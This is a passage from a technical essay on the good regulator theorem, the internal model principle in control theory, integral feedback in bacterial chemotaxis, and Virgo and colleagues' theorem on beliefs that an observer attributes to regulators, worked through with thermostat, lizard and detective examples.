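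These results show that a regulator performs poorly if it forgets the wrong things, but they don't show that a regulator with slightly less memory has a slightly blurred posterior. With only two memory values, the best memory for ordinary jobs records whether at least one alarm rang, and the best for rush jobs records whether both did. Each has an entropy of 0.92 bits, and neither is better for both jobs. *Natural Abstraction* proves more generally that a memory too small to distinguish all the posteriors can't be the best of its size for every task. Below that size, what a regulator should remember depends on how common each task is and how much is at stake in it.

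Even for a single task, the best small memory may have nothing in common with the best larger one. Suppose someone sees a card from a pack with three suits and four cards in each, numbered 1 to 4. After the card is hidden, they can win 1 for naming its suit correctly or 1.2 for naming its number correctly. With a memory of three values, they should store the suit and win 1 every time, because storing numbers would win at most 0.9 on average. With four values, they should store the number, which is independent of the suit, and win 1.2 every time. *Natural Abstraction* shows that the best memory can change in this way at any number of successive sizes.

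Another commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a regulator with only approximate knowledge of its future observations and tasks would risk overfitting if it cut its memory to exactly what that knowledge required. The count of alarms is the minimal memory only if both alarms are equally reliable. If the owner later discovers that the first alarm is much more reliable than the second, only a regulator that kept the full record can reinterpret the past alarms.

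The same discussion applied the theorem to neural networks. Training data correspond to X, the trained weights to M, and a new input, such as an image to classify, to Y. The network no longer has its training data when the new input arrives, so whatever it uses from them must be in the weights. One commenter doubted that any training set is varied enough to make every difference between posteriors matter, and suggested that a network would instead store whatever had mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth basically agreed, but said that matching the theorem's variables to the parts of a network would take careful work for each type of network. He considered the theorem a side project, and thought it more promising to ask when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment and not just its input-output behaviour.

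## The internal model principle: reproducing the disturbance inside the controller

When a regulator runs continuously, its memory can change in step with the environment as well as summarize past observations. In the 1970s, control theorists proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect regulator's memory must change in step with the environment. They call this result the internal model principle. The "model" is a part of the controller that generates the same signals as the disturbance the controller has to cancel.

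### A constant disturbance

Suppose that x, the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than its target, obeys

x′ = −x + u + d

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, u is the controller's action (positive for heating, negative for cooling) and d is a disturbance, such as sunshine through a window. The controller observes only x, which it has to keep at zero. If d = 1 and the controller does nothing, the room warms until x = 1, where −x and d cancel.

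A proportional controller acts in proportion to the error. With a gain of 9, u = −9x, so x′ = −10x + 1 and the room settles at x = 0.1. A gain of 99 reduces the error to 0.01, but no gain removes it, because the controller cools the room only while the room is too warm. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, writes that in general, error feedback alone can shrink the final error only with a high gain.

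An integral controller also has a stored value, m, which accumulates the error:

m′ = x
u = −m

The room can settle only when m stops changing, which requires x = 0. The equation for the room then becomes 0 = −m + d, so m = 1 and the controller's action cancels the sunshine. If the sun goes behind a cloud and d falls to 0.3, the room is too cool for a while, m falls, and the error returns to zero with m = 0.3. This integral action is the "I" in the widely used PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller.

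Once the error is zero, the stored value obeys m′ = 0, the same equation that a constant disturbance obeys, d′ = 0. The controller therefore has the disturbance's law of change built in, and its errors determine the particular value. An integral controller does have to wait for an error, which Conant and Ashby thought primitive, but it needs errors only until m has the right value.

### An oscillating disturbance

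Suppose the disturbance oscillates, with d = sin t. Without a controller, x swings 0.71 degrees either side of zero. With the integral controller it swings 1 degree, because x = sin t and m = −cos t satisfy both equations. The stored value m lags a quarter of a cycle behind the disturbance, so a controller that models the wrong kind of disturbance performs worse here than no controller.

A controller with two stored values can remove the error:

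m₁′ = m₂ + x
m₂′ = −m₁
u = −m₁

When x = 0, these equations describe an oscillator with the same frequency as the disturbance. The oscillator can produce a sinusoid of any amplitude and phase, and the error pushes it towards the one that matches d. In the end x = 0 and m₁ = sin t.

The oscillator's frequency must match the disturbance's. If the disturbance oscillates 10% faster than the oscillator, an error of 0.23 degrees remains. Under a constant disturbance of 1, this controller settles with m₁ = 0 and x = 1, the same x as with no controller. A room with both kinds of disturbance needs both an integrator and an oscillator.

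Control theorists call the source of the disturbances the exosystem. Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, describe it as an equation whose starting state the designer doesn't know. They place this case between two extremes. If the controller could measure the disturbance in real time, the problem would be much simpler, but they consider that unrealistic. If the designer knew nothing about the disturbance, the controller could at best keep the error within some bound. In the middle case, the designer knows, for example, the frequency of a sinusoid but not its size or timing. More recent adaptive methods can also handle an unknown frequency.

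The controller doesn't need a model of every disturbance. *A fractional representation approach to the robust regulation problem* (Laakkonen, 2022) specifies a copy of only the "unstable dynamics" of the signals, which here means the part that doesn't die away. A draught that fades after someone closes a door needs no model, because its effect on the room fades too.

### Why the model is necessary

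Suppose a controller has brought the error to zero and keeps it there. Then x and x′ are both zero, and the equation for the room reduces to u = −d. If the controller's only input is the error, it now receives only zeros, yet it must keep producing −d. It must therefore generate that signal internally. If it can do this for every disturbance in a family, it contains a generator for the whole family.

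This argument assumes that the controller responds only to the error. A light sensor on the window could measure d directly, and a wire could then set u = −d. That controller would regulate perfectly with no memory and no generator. To exclude it, one has to require that regulation survive changes in the plant, which is the control theorists' word for whatever the controller acts on, here the room and its heating and cooling equipment. Suppose the equipment loses a tenth of its power:

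x′ = −x + 0.9u + d

With d = 1, the controller with the light sensor now leaves an error of 0.1. The integral controller still reaches x = 0, because m keeps rising until it is 1.11.

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved the general result for linear systems with any number of inputs and outputs. They required the system to remain stable and the error to go to zero despite small changes of specified types in the system's parameters. Any controller that achieves this must use feedback of the regulated variable and must contain, inside the feedback loop, a "suitably reduplicated model" of the disturbance and of any moving target. Conversely, Isidori and Marconi note that in a stable loop, error feedback and an internal model are enough to keep regulation perfect despite such changes.

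"Reduplicated" means, roughly, that each regulated variable needs its own copy. If the same sunshine warms two rooms, but the equipment in one has lost a tenth of its power, the controller needs a stored value of 1.11 for that room and 1 for the other. Because either machine may weaken without the other, a single stored value can't serve both rooms.

The value of m, 1.11, is the action needed to cancel the disturbance, not the disturbance itself. An engineer who found 1.11 in the memory would need to know the power of the equipment to work out how strong the sunshine was, much as someone with the count of alarms needed to know how reliable the alarms were to work out a probability.

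The difference is greater in nonlinear systems. Suppose the room responds to the square of the disturbance, so that x′ = −x + u + d² with d = sin t. To keep x at zero, the controller must produce

u = −sin² t = −½ + ½ cos 2t

The controller therefore needs an integrator and an oscillator at twice the disturbance's frequency, but nothing at the disturbance's own frequency. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) traces how control theorists came to define the internal model by this required input. It also reports that no controller with finitely many stored values can guarantee zero error for nonlinear plants that may change in arbitrary ways. The example suggests a possible reason, since an unknown nonlinearity could add oscillations at three, four or any number of times the original frequency, and each would need its own oscillator.

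### Wonham's abstract version

Wonham (1976) proved a version of the principle for abstract automata, machines that move from one state to the next in discrete steps. This version uses no differential equations, so it is not limited to linear systems.

Suppose a day has four periods: a cold night, a mild morning, a hot afternoon and a mild evening. To stay comfortable, a house needs heating at night, cooling in the afternoon and neither in the morning or evening. Its controller has a dial with four positions: "heat", "off", "cool" and a second "off". It senses only whether the house is comfortable. At the end of each period, the dial moves on one position if the house is comfortable and otherwise stays where it is.

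If the dial starts at "heat" on a hot afternoon, it stays there through the evening until night, when the house needs heating. From then on, the dial stays synchronized with the day, and the house is always comfortable. The dial also synchronizes within a day from any other starting position.

To state the theorem, let q be the state of everything together (weather, house and controller), let F(q) be the next state, and let m(q) be the controller's part of q. Let A be the set of states in which the whole system ends up. In this example A has four members, one for each period, with the dial in the matching position. There are three conditions:

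- *Perfect regulation.* From every starting state, the system eventually enters A and stays there, and the error is zero throughout A.
- *Autonomy.* Within A, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- *Detectability.* If two states in A are different, the controller's states differ either at once or at some later step.

The theorem is then:

*No two states in A have the same controller state, and the controller follows a rule G of its own, with G(m(q)) = m(F(q)).*

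For the proof, suppose that two states in A have the same controller state. By autonomy, their next controller states are also the same. Both next states are still in A, so the same argument applies at every later step. The controller states therefore never differ, and by detectability the two original states are the same. Autonomy also means that each controller state has only one possible successor within A, and the rule G is the function that gives it.

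Wonham also requires each state of the outside world, here the weather, to occur in exactly one member of A. The controller's states then match those of the outside world one to one, and G copies the way the outside world changes. In the house, anyone who sees the dial knows the current period and can predict the next one by imagining the dial one position further on.

This model contains more than a function from states to actions. By Conant and Ashby's standard, a simplest optimal regulator could treat morning and evening alike, because both are mild and need no heating or cooling. The dial must be in a different state for each, because a hot afternoon follows morning and a cold night follows evening.

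### Integral feedback in bacteria

*Escherichia coli* bacteria find food by swimming in fairly straight runs, interrupted by random changes of direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, these changes become less frequent. If the concentration stays at its new level, the bacterium soon changes direction about as often as before. Biologists call this perfect adaptation if the frequency returns exactly to its original level.

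Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler had found that this adaptation remains precise despite large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved. That would be unlikely if adaptation relied on two opposing effects having exactly the right strength. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) explained the finding in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* by showing that Barkai and Leibler's mathematical model of the process contains integral feedback. They also argued that any robust mechanism for perfect adaptation needs some form of integral control.

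The regulated outcome is the activity of a signalling protein, and the stored value is the number of methyl groups on the cell's receptors. The attractant lowers the protein's activity, and the receptors then gain methyl groups until the activity returns to its resting value. The amount of methylation then reflects the concentration of attractant, just as m came to equal d in the sunlit room. In the control theorists' sense, the bacterium has a model of its surroundings, although this model can represent only a constant concentration.

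Here the principle gave biologists something like the guidance Conant and Ashby had hoped to give physiologists. Bin and colleagues recommend using it this way, to rule out some mechanisms and suggest which components to look for. But they point out that Francis and Wonham's theorem fits living things poorly. It requires a controller that keeps working while the plant around it changes, whereas a cell regulates itself and has no obvious boundary between controller and plant.

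They therefore review a version by Eduardo Sontag that doesn't need this boundary. It replaces robustness with the requirement that the output react to sudden changes in the input. Without some such requirement, a system whose output never changes would count as perfectly adapted even though it contains no model of anything. Sontag's version also has some technical conditions and excludes disturbances that grow without limit, such as a concentration that keeps rising steadily.

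One of the examples in the review is a common arrangement in cells called an incoherent feedforward loop. A stimulus d promotes the output z directly, but it also promotes an intermediate substance v, which inhibits z. With all the constants set to 1, the equations are

v′ = d − v
z′ = d/v − z

For any constant d, v settles at d and z settles at 1. If d jumps from 1 to 2, z rises because v takes time to catch up, and then returns to 1. Nothing in the equations seems to measure z and correct it. But consider the quantity g = z − ln v, which changes at the rate

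g′ = z′ − v′/v = (d/v − z) − (d/v − 1) = 1 − z

So g accumulates the error, exactly as the stored value of an integral controller does, and its final value of 1 − ln d records the stimulus. The principle holds, but the integrator is a combination of two concentrations, not a separate part. An experimenter would find that v follows the stimulus, but would find no substance whose level responds to the error alone. Such a structural claim is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the structure may appear only when the system is described in the right quantities.

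The principle also applies only to controllers that reduce the error to exactly zero. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for them. If so, the argument for a model is much weaker. In the sunlit room, a proportional controller with a gain of 99 leaves an error of 0.01 and has no memory. A leaky integrator, with m′ = x − 0.01m, leaves almost the same error but stores 0.99, which is close to the true value of d. An observer who knew only the size of the error couldn't tell whether the controller had an approximate model or none.

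### What the controller has a model of

An integral controller contains no description of the room's insulation or the power of its cooling equipment. Its designer needs to know something about both, since a badly tuned controller can make the temperature swing more and more widely. But the principle requires the controller itself to contain only a model of the disturbance, or of the action that cancels it, not of the whole environment.

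Wonham and Bin et al. both quote the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote that an internal model of reality lets us predict events before they occur. Neuroscientists who look for internal models in the brain often mean something that computes the sensory consequences of a movement. An integrator can't do this. It can continue a constant signal, but it can't predict what would happen if the controller acted differently. Wonham wrote that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence", and left learning and adaptation as open problems.

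The abstract theorem also covers only the states in A, where regulation is already perfect. While the dial is still out of step with the day, its position need not correspond to anything, even though this is when a regulator has to correct the error and a model of the environment would seem most useful.

### How much the assumptions contribute

The proof of the abstract theorem is short because autonomy and detectability together nearly amount to its conclusion. If we assumed that no two states in A share a controller state, the rule G would follow immediately. We could take the controller's state, find the only member of A that contains it, move the whole system forward one step and read off the new controller state. One could therefore treat the theorem as a definition of "internal model". Its value as a discovery about regulators depends on how many real regulators meet its conditions.

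The autonomy assumption is meant to express error feedback. A controller that reacts only to errors receives no input while the error is zero, so it has to run on its own. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call autonomy a strong assumption that many control strategies violate. For example, if the target is a range, such as 19 to 25 °C, and random gusts of wind disturb the room, the controller has to react to the gusts while the temperature is still within the range. A controller that measures the weather and acts before the room's temperature changes isn't autonomous either, even if it regulates perfectly.

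Autonomy also requires the environment to change predictably. If a coin toss decided each day whether the afternoon would be hot or mild, no deterministic controller running on its own could keep matching the weather. The theorems about posterior distributions allow for chance, but most of them consider a single decision, whereas the abstract principle covers an environment that changes over time.

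Wonham argues for autonomy by supposing that regulation stays perfect under many possible changes to the system, and that these changes can put the outside world and the plant into every possible state while the controller's correct next state remains the same. If so, the controller's next state cannot depend on the outside world or the plant. But this supposition comes close to assuming autonomy. It also doesn't seem to fit integral control, the principle's best-known example, in which weaker equipment changes the stored value from 1 to 1.11.

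Baltieri and colleagues are most doubtful about the condition that each state of the outside world occurs in exactly one member of A, which they find hard to motivate. Suppose the house has two identical heaters, and the controller always uses whichever one it happened to use first. Each cold night then occurs in two members of A, one for each heater, so the condition fails even though the choice of heater makes no difference to regulation. One can still tell the period from the controller's state, because that state identifies the member of A, which includes the weather. But the controller no longer matches the weather one to one.

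They also prove a more general theorem that requires neither this condition nor detectability. In this theorem, the controller is a model of the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. "Model" here means a homomorphism from the whole system onto the controller that preserves how states change. They also give this model a Bayesian interpretation, but observations make no difference in it.

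Without the detectability assumption, the theorem also admits "trivial models", in which the controller and the rest of the system change independently. An example is a house so well insulated that it is always comfortable, with a kitchen clock that shows the wrong time. If we call the clock the controller, regulation is perfect and the controller runs on its own. The map from the whole system to the clock meets the definition of a model, although the clock gives no information about the weather.

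Detectability excludes this clock, but Wonham observes that one could do without the condition by replacing the outside world with its "observable factor", which means merging any states that the controller's behaviour never distinguishes. Merging is reasonable up to a point, since one can't expect a controller to track differences that never affect it. But if the controller in the insulated house is a switch that is always off, it has only one state, so all the states of the weather merge into one and the controller matches its environment perfectly. The number of states left after merging therefore matters as much as the match.

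Even a match between many states may have nothing to do with control. A correctly set kitchen clock goes through the same cycle as the weather, and its states match the four periods one to one. It meets every condition the proof uses, yet the house would be just as comfortable without it. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* argues that one can construct such cases whenever the supposed controller contains something that works as a clock. The clock also differs from the dial in a way the theorem does not cover. If the weather skipped a period, the house with the dial would become uncomfortable and the dial would get back into step, while the clock would stay wrong.

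One way to improve the principle would be to ask how much the controller's next action, in each state of the whole system, reveals about F. The house with the dial has sixteen combinations of period and position. If the dial is about to move from "heat" to "off", the next combination must be one of four, one for each period. If the system is also known to stay in A, only one remains. This approach also applies outside A, and it allows a model to be partial. But so far it gives only a definition. It does not assume that the controller achieves anything, so it cannot show that better regulators have better models. The kitchen clock, if correctly set, also does as well as the dial by this standard, because the definition does not require the comfort of the house to depend on the controller.

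## Beliefs that an observer attributes to a regulator

The kitchen clock is a controller only because someone chose to call it one. Virgo and colleagues include such choices in their theory. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. Those beliefs depend partly on the regulator's behavior and partly on the observer's choices, so the theorem does not specify the structure of what the regulator stores.

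### Two coupled machines

Suppose the regulator has an internal state m, and its action r(m) depends only on that state. The environment has a state s. When the regulator takes action r, the environment moves to a new state s′ and produces an observation x, which we can write as e(s, r) = (s′, x). The regulator then moves to a new internal state u(m, x). One step of the whole system is therefore

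(m, s) → (u(m, x), s′), where (s′, x) = e(s, r(m))

Virgo and colleagues borrow the terms "Moore machine" and "Mealy machine" for the two halves, which can be any two things, mechanical or not, that affect each other in discrete steps, provided neither involves chance.

The observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs (m, s) that count as success. If the task is to keep a room comfortable, G contains every pair with a comfortable room. If an animal has to regulate its own temperature, that temperature is part of m, and G contains every pair in which it is healthy.

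A system that starts in G may still leave it later. Virgo and colleagues therefore call the regulator good if there is a regulating set, here Q, with three properties:

- Q contains at least one pair.
- Q is forward-closed, which means that the successor of any pair in Q is also in Q.
- Every pair in Q is also in G.

A system that starts in Q never leaves G. Wonham's theorem required every starting state to lead eventually into his set A, but states outside Q need never enter Q. It is enough that there is one starting point from which the system never leaves G.

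### The equivalence

The beliefs in this theorem are possibilistic, which means that they are sets of states held possible, with no probabilities attached. Suppose someone knows that the environment's state is in a set B, takes action r and then observes x. The new state must be in

update(B, r, x) = {s′ : e(s, r) = (s′, x) for some s in B}

This resembles a belief-state update in control theory. The person predicts where each possible state would lead, then discards every prediction that doesn't match the observation.

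To attribute beliefs to the regulator, the observer assigns a set ψ(m) of environment states to each internal state m. These beliefs are consistent if, for every m and x,

update(ψ(m), r(m), x) ⊆ ψ(u(m, x))

The new belief must include every state that the old belief and the observation leave possible. It may also include other states, because Virgo and colleagues let the imagined reasoner forget information that the task no longer requires.

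The regulating set supplies a suitable ψ. Let ψ(m) contain every s for which (m, s) is in Q. Then:

*Q is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent.*

The proof follows from the definitions. Q is forward-closed if, whenever s is in ψ(m) and e(s, r(m)) = (s′, x), the new state s′ is in ψ(u(m, x)). For fixed m and x, the set of all such s′ is update(ψ(m), r(m), x). Q is therefore forward-closed exactly when this set is always contained in ψ(u(m, x)), which is the consistency condition.

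The goal translates in the same way. Let φ(m) contain every s for which (m, s) is in G. Then Q lies inside G exactly when ψ(m) ⊆ φ(m) for every m, so that the goal is met in every state the regulator "believes" possible. Q contains at least one pair exactly when at least one of the beliefs is not the empty set. Together these give the theorem:

*A regulator is good, with regulating set Q, exactly when the beliefs ψ are consistent, are not all empty and always imply that the goal is met.*

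The attributed beliefs are also true if the system starts in Q, because the actual state s is then always in ψ(m). Other interpretations may be possible, and the beliefs need not match a posterior distribution in the way that Wentworth's theorem requires.

The proof is short because ψ and φ are Q and G in another notation, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore shows that two descriptions fit the same cases, without adding any assumption about regulators or any new fact about how they work.

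### A thermostat with two beliefs

Suppose a room has four possible temperatures, 1 to 4, of which 2 and 3 are good. At each step, heating raises the temperature by one and leaving the heater off lowers it by one, except that it can't go above 4 or below 1. A thermostat has two internal states, "heat" and "off". After it acts, it reads the new temperature as low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). A low reading puts it in the "heat" state and a high reading puts it in "off".

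| Device now | Temperature now | Device next | Temperature next |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat | 1 | heat | 2 |
| heat | 2 | off | 3 |
| heat | 3 | off | 4 |
| heat | 4 | off | 4 |
| off | 1 | heat | 1 |
| off | 2 | heat | 1 |
| off | 3 | heat | 2 |
| off | 4 | off | 3 |

Four of these pairs have a good temperature. Two of them, (heat, 3) and (off, 2), lead straight to a bad one. The other two, (heat, 2) and (off, 3), lead to each other, so the only regulating set is

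Q = {(heat, 2), (off, 3)}

Each device state therefore corresponds to a definite belief: ψ(heat) = {2} and ψ(off) = {3}. The sensor can't distinguish 2 from 1, but ψ(heat) excludes 1 because the system is assumed to be already in Q.

These beliefs are consistent. If the temperature is 2 and the device heats, the next temperature is 3 and the reading is high. The device then switches off, and its new belief is correct. Under the original belief a low reading is impossible, so updating on one would leave an empty set of states. The empty set is a subset of every set, so consistency does not constrain how the device responds to a reading that its belief excludes.

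Such readings matter when something goes wrong, for example when someone opens a window while the device is in the state "heat" and the temperature drops to 1. The attributed belief that the temperature is 2 is now false. The device heats, the temperature rises to 2, and the reading is low. The device stays in "heat", and the belief is true again. This thermostat reaches Q within two steps from any starting pair, but the theorem doesn't require it to. Rewiring it so that a low reading after heating switched it off would leave Q and ψ unchanged.

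A timer that heats on alternate steps and has no sensor would have the same regulating set and the same beliefs. But if it started in "heat" at a temperature of 3, the room would alternate between 4 and 3 forever. Most people would say the thermostat responds to the room and the timer doesn't, but the two differ only outside Q.

### What the observer chooses

Suppose the room is a greenhouse whose plants thrive at all four temperatures. The device and the room behave as before, but every pair is now good, so there are several regulating sets to choose from.

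| Pairs in Q | Belief in "heat" | Belief in "off" |
|---|---|---|
| (heat, 2), (off, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| (heat, 1), (heat, 2), (off, 3), (off, 4) | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| all eight | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |

The middle row is probably the most natural interpretation, since the belief is just the last reading. Here observations affect the update: if the temperature is 1 or 2 and the device heats, a low reading means that the temperature is now 2 and a high reading means that it is now 3. After the low reading, the device loses information, because its new belief is "1 or 2" although only 2 is possible. In the bottom row, the device has no information about the temperature. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one row over the others.

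An observer can always choose the largest regulating set, which is the union of all of them, but that choice may hide what a regulator does. For instance, a lizard might have a body temperature that also runs from 1 to 4, with 2 and 3 healthy. It basks in the sun at 1 or 2, which warms it by one, and moves to the shade at 3 or 4, which cools it by one. Its internal state is its body temperature, and the environment's state is the place, sun or shade, where it ended the last step. Wherever it was, it always goes from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 2. The largest regulating set therefore contains both places at both healthy temperatures, so an observer who chooses it attributes to the lizard no belief about where it is. An observer who chooses only (2, shade) and (3, sun) attributes to the lizard constant knowledge of where it is.

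Virgo and colleagues draw the informal corollary from such cases that any system that regulates itself well has a model of its environment, even though its goal concerns only its own body. They connect this with enactivism, an approach in cognitive science which holds that meaning arises from an organism's need to maintain itself. The lizard fits the corollary, but under the largest regulating set its model contains no information about the one thing in its environment that varies.

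The observer also decides which machine is the regulator. The definition treats the two machines alike, apart from a technical difference in when each produces its output, so one could call the room the regulator and interpret a temperature of 2 as its belief that the device is about to heat. The observer chooses the good set too, which Virgo and colleagues suggest might come from a designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about how a species evolved.

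### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues show how little the theorem can require by applying it to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and one action, staying put. The environment may be complicated, with draughts and people coming and going, but the doorstop is a good regulator as long as there is some set of circumstances in which it keeps the door open indefinitely. The observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in that set. This belief is true at every step and never changes, because the doorstop has no other internal state to which the observer could assign a different belief.

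Their opposite case is a detective, who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects until only the culprit is left. A small version has four suspects: a tall, dark-haired butler; a short, dark-haired cook; a tall, fair-haired gardener; and a short, fair-haired maid. The detective asks one witness about the culprit's hair and another about the culprit's height, and must name the culprit by the third day.

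Under the largest regulating set, the detective at first believes that any of the four suspects could be guilty. After the first witness reports dark hair, the internal state changes and the belief narrows to the butler and the cook. The belief excludes the gardener because, if the gardener were guilty, the detective would wrongly accuse the butler or the cook. After the second witness, only one suspect remains. In this case, the observer's interpretation matches what we would ordinarily say the detective knows.

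But even this match depends on the choice of Q. The cases in which the butler is guilty form a regulating set by themselves, since the butler stays guilty throughout. An observer who chose that set would interpret the detective as certain of the butler's guilt before speaking to anyone. A worse detective, who always accuses the butler without asking questions, also counts as a good regulator by the definition, because the butler is guilty in at least one starting state.

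The definition is demanding in other respects. If a controller lets the room get cold one night in a hundred, whatever state it starts in, it has no regulating set and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Virgo and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to systems involving chance. Most of the regulators in the theorems about posterior distributions make occasional mistakes, so covering them would require such an extension.

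### Beliefs that no observation changes

A few months earlier, the same four researchers (Baltieri and colleagues) had connected the internal model principle with Bayesian reasoning. Their general version of the principle includes a homomorphism that maps the whole system's states onto the controller's. They defined the belief for each controller state m as the set of all whole-system states that map to m.

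In the four-period day described earlier, a lamp could be on at night and in the afternoon, and off in the morning and evening. When the lamp is on, an observer attributes to it the belief that the period is night or afternoon. One period later the lamp is off, and the attributed belief is that the period is morning or evening. This belief stays true without any input because the lamp changes in step with the day.

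Baltieri and colleagues prove that beliefs obtained in this way always have a consistent interpretation as Bayesian filtering, the process of updating beliefs about a changing state from observations. Their version is possibilistic, and the observations play no part in it. Suppose a thermometer shows that it is night. A good reasoner would conclude that morning comes next, but the lamp has no way to store that conclusion. The theorem gets round this by replacing the real day with an approximate one, in which each period can lead to any period that the lamp doesn't distinguish from the true next one. In the approximate day, night may lead to morning or evening. Learning that it is night then gives no information about what comes next, so a reasoner who ignores the thermometer makes no mistake. (The later definition by Virgo and colleagues handles the lamp more simply, as a reasoner who forgets.)

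Beliefs of this kind also never overlap, because each whole-system state maps to only one controller state. The detective's beliefs do overlap, since the butler is a suspect both before and after the first witness speaks. A model in the control sense therefore can't narrow down possibilities as an investigation does, and can only move from one belief to the next on a fixed schedule.

The thermostat is like the lamp under the strict goal and like the detective under the middle interpretation of the greenhouse. When only 2 and 3 are good, the device alternates between its two states, and each reading is the only one its belief allows. When the belief is "1 or 2", the reading determines what the device does next. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a filtering interpretation is a more general notion of model than the one in the internal model principle.

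### Being a model and having one

Virgo and colleagues take their distinction between being a model and having one from *Being a beast machine* (Seth and Tsakiris, 2018), an article on how regulating the body underlies the sense of self. If a regulator *is* a model, the map goes from the system's states to the regulator's, and if it *has* one, the map goes from the regulator's states to sets of system states. On this reading, the theorem about the lamp shows that being a model implies having one.

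The distinction resembles one between crude and sophisticated regulators, which others have drawn in similar words. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, Seth separates implicit models from explicit ones. His example of an implicit model is the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the governor spins faster, two metal balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the throttle. The position of the balls corresponds to the engine's speed, but no part of the device computes a prediction. Seth thinks such a controller is enough when circumstances are stable and each disturbance can be met with a straightforward response. When many causes could produce the same sensory signal, he thinks it helps to infer the most likely cause explicitly, and that brains do this.

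A regulator doesn't need anything explicit to have a model in Virgo and colleagues' sense. In a version of the engine with discrete steps, an observer could assign a set of speeds to each position of the balls, and the governor would count as having beliefs. Virgo and colleagues concede that, because an observer supplies the beliefs, one could equally say their result is about regulators that *are* models. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats having a model and being one as parts of a continuum, in which the more minimal models are partly absorbed into an organism's body or spread across its behaviour. It says the good regulator theorem requires an organism to "have, or embody," a model. That wording covers almost everything between a governor and a brain, so anyone who uses the theorem to argue that the brain has explicit models needs separate evidence.

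The same uncertainty affects the free energy principle, a theory on which living things persist by keeping their sensory states unsurprising. Its defenders often say that an organism is a model of its environment. *On Bayesian mechanics* explains that this is partly shorthand for saying that the organism instantiates the statistical relations in a mathematical model of it. *Living models or life modelled?* (2020) objects that such talk confuses models that scientists use with models that organisms use. The notion of a model becomes trivial if every organism that fits the mathematics has one, and a state doesn't represent something in the world merely by varying with it. Virgo and colleagues began their work partly to find out what one version of the free energy principle claims, and they don't know whether their theorem has a precise relation to it. They avoid the confusion about whose model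 it is by assigning the model to the observer as much as to the regulator, but the complaint about triviality still applies to their account.

### The intentional stance

The idea that beliefs depend on an interpreter comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). One can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that anything whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. An observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Virgo and colleagues similarly hold that the interpretation is optional, but that the patterns in the system's behaviour that make it possible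 are real.

Dennett gave an example similar to the doorstop, the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could interpret the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This interpretation always correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett disqualified the lectern because the intentional stance adds no predictive power in this case. The interpreter already knew that it would do nothing, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

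The same test separates some of the cases above. If the thermostat's goal is to keep the temperature at 2 or 3, it should heat when it believes the temperature is 2, because switching off would lower the temperature to 1, and it should switch off when it believes the temperature is 3. Its belief and goal together predict what it does. In the greenhouse, every temperature is good, so either action would meet the goal, and none of the three interpretations predicts which one the device will take. The doorstop has only one action, so there is nothing to predict.

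Dennett also pointed out that a thermostat's beliefs are hardly about anything in particular. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. Under the theorem, if the two-state device would also regulate a tank with four water levels, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about water, even while it hangs on a living-room wall. Virgo and colleagues note that the environment in the interpretation need not be the one the regulator is actually in.

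Dennett's remedy was to imagine giving the thermostat more connections to the world. It might see whether the people in the room are shivering, know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another setting in which the device would work, and so reduces the number of satisfactory interpretations, until for practical purposes only one may be left. He thought this constrained what a genuine believer could be like inside, since a device with so many abilities must have a complex internal organisation. His argument is about complicated regulators, though, and the theorem also applies to simple ones.

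### Degrees of triviality

Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies even to doorstops, which may make it seem to show very little. They reply that any theorem about *every* good regulator has to cover doorstops, since they do hold doors open, and theirs allows some models to be more trivial than others. A model is less trivial the more closely the regulator is "intertwined" with its environment, as the detective is. Many of the simple agents studied in artificial life fall between the doorstop and the detective, because they rely partly on their own internal states and partly on how their bodies and surroundings behave.

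This is a good defence of the theorem, and it explains why agents with no apparent model aren't counterexamples. But it also makes the existence of a model uninformative. Anything Conant and Ashby hoped to learn about brains would have to come from the degree of intertwining, which Virgo and colleagues don't define. They don't claim otherwise, and they don't think their result requires designers of regulators to start by building a model.

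One simple measure of the degree is how much a regulator's internal state reveals about the environment within Q. For the doorstop, this is 0 bits. For the thermostat under its strict goal, it is 1 bit, because the temperature alternates between two values and the thermostat's state identifies which. If all four suspects are equally likely, the detective's final state carries 2 bits about the culprit. Ruffini would instead measure the information that the regulator's program shares with the world's program, which for a doorstop can be no more than the few bits needed to describe it. Neither measure is conclusive, because the timer scores as well as the thermostat on the first, and a long program may score well on the second through shared information that it never uses.

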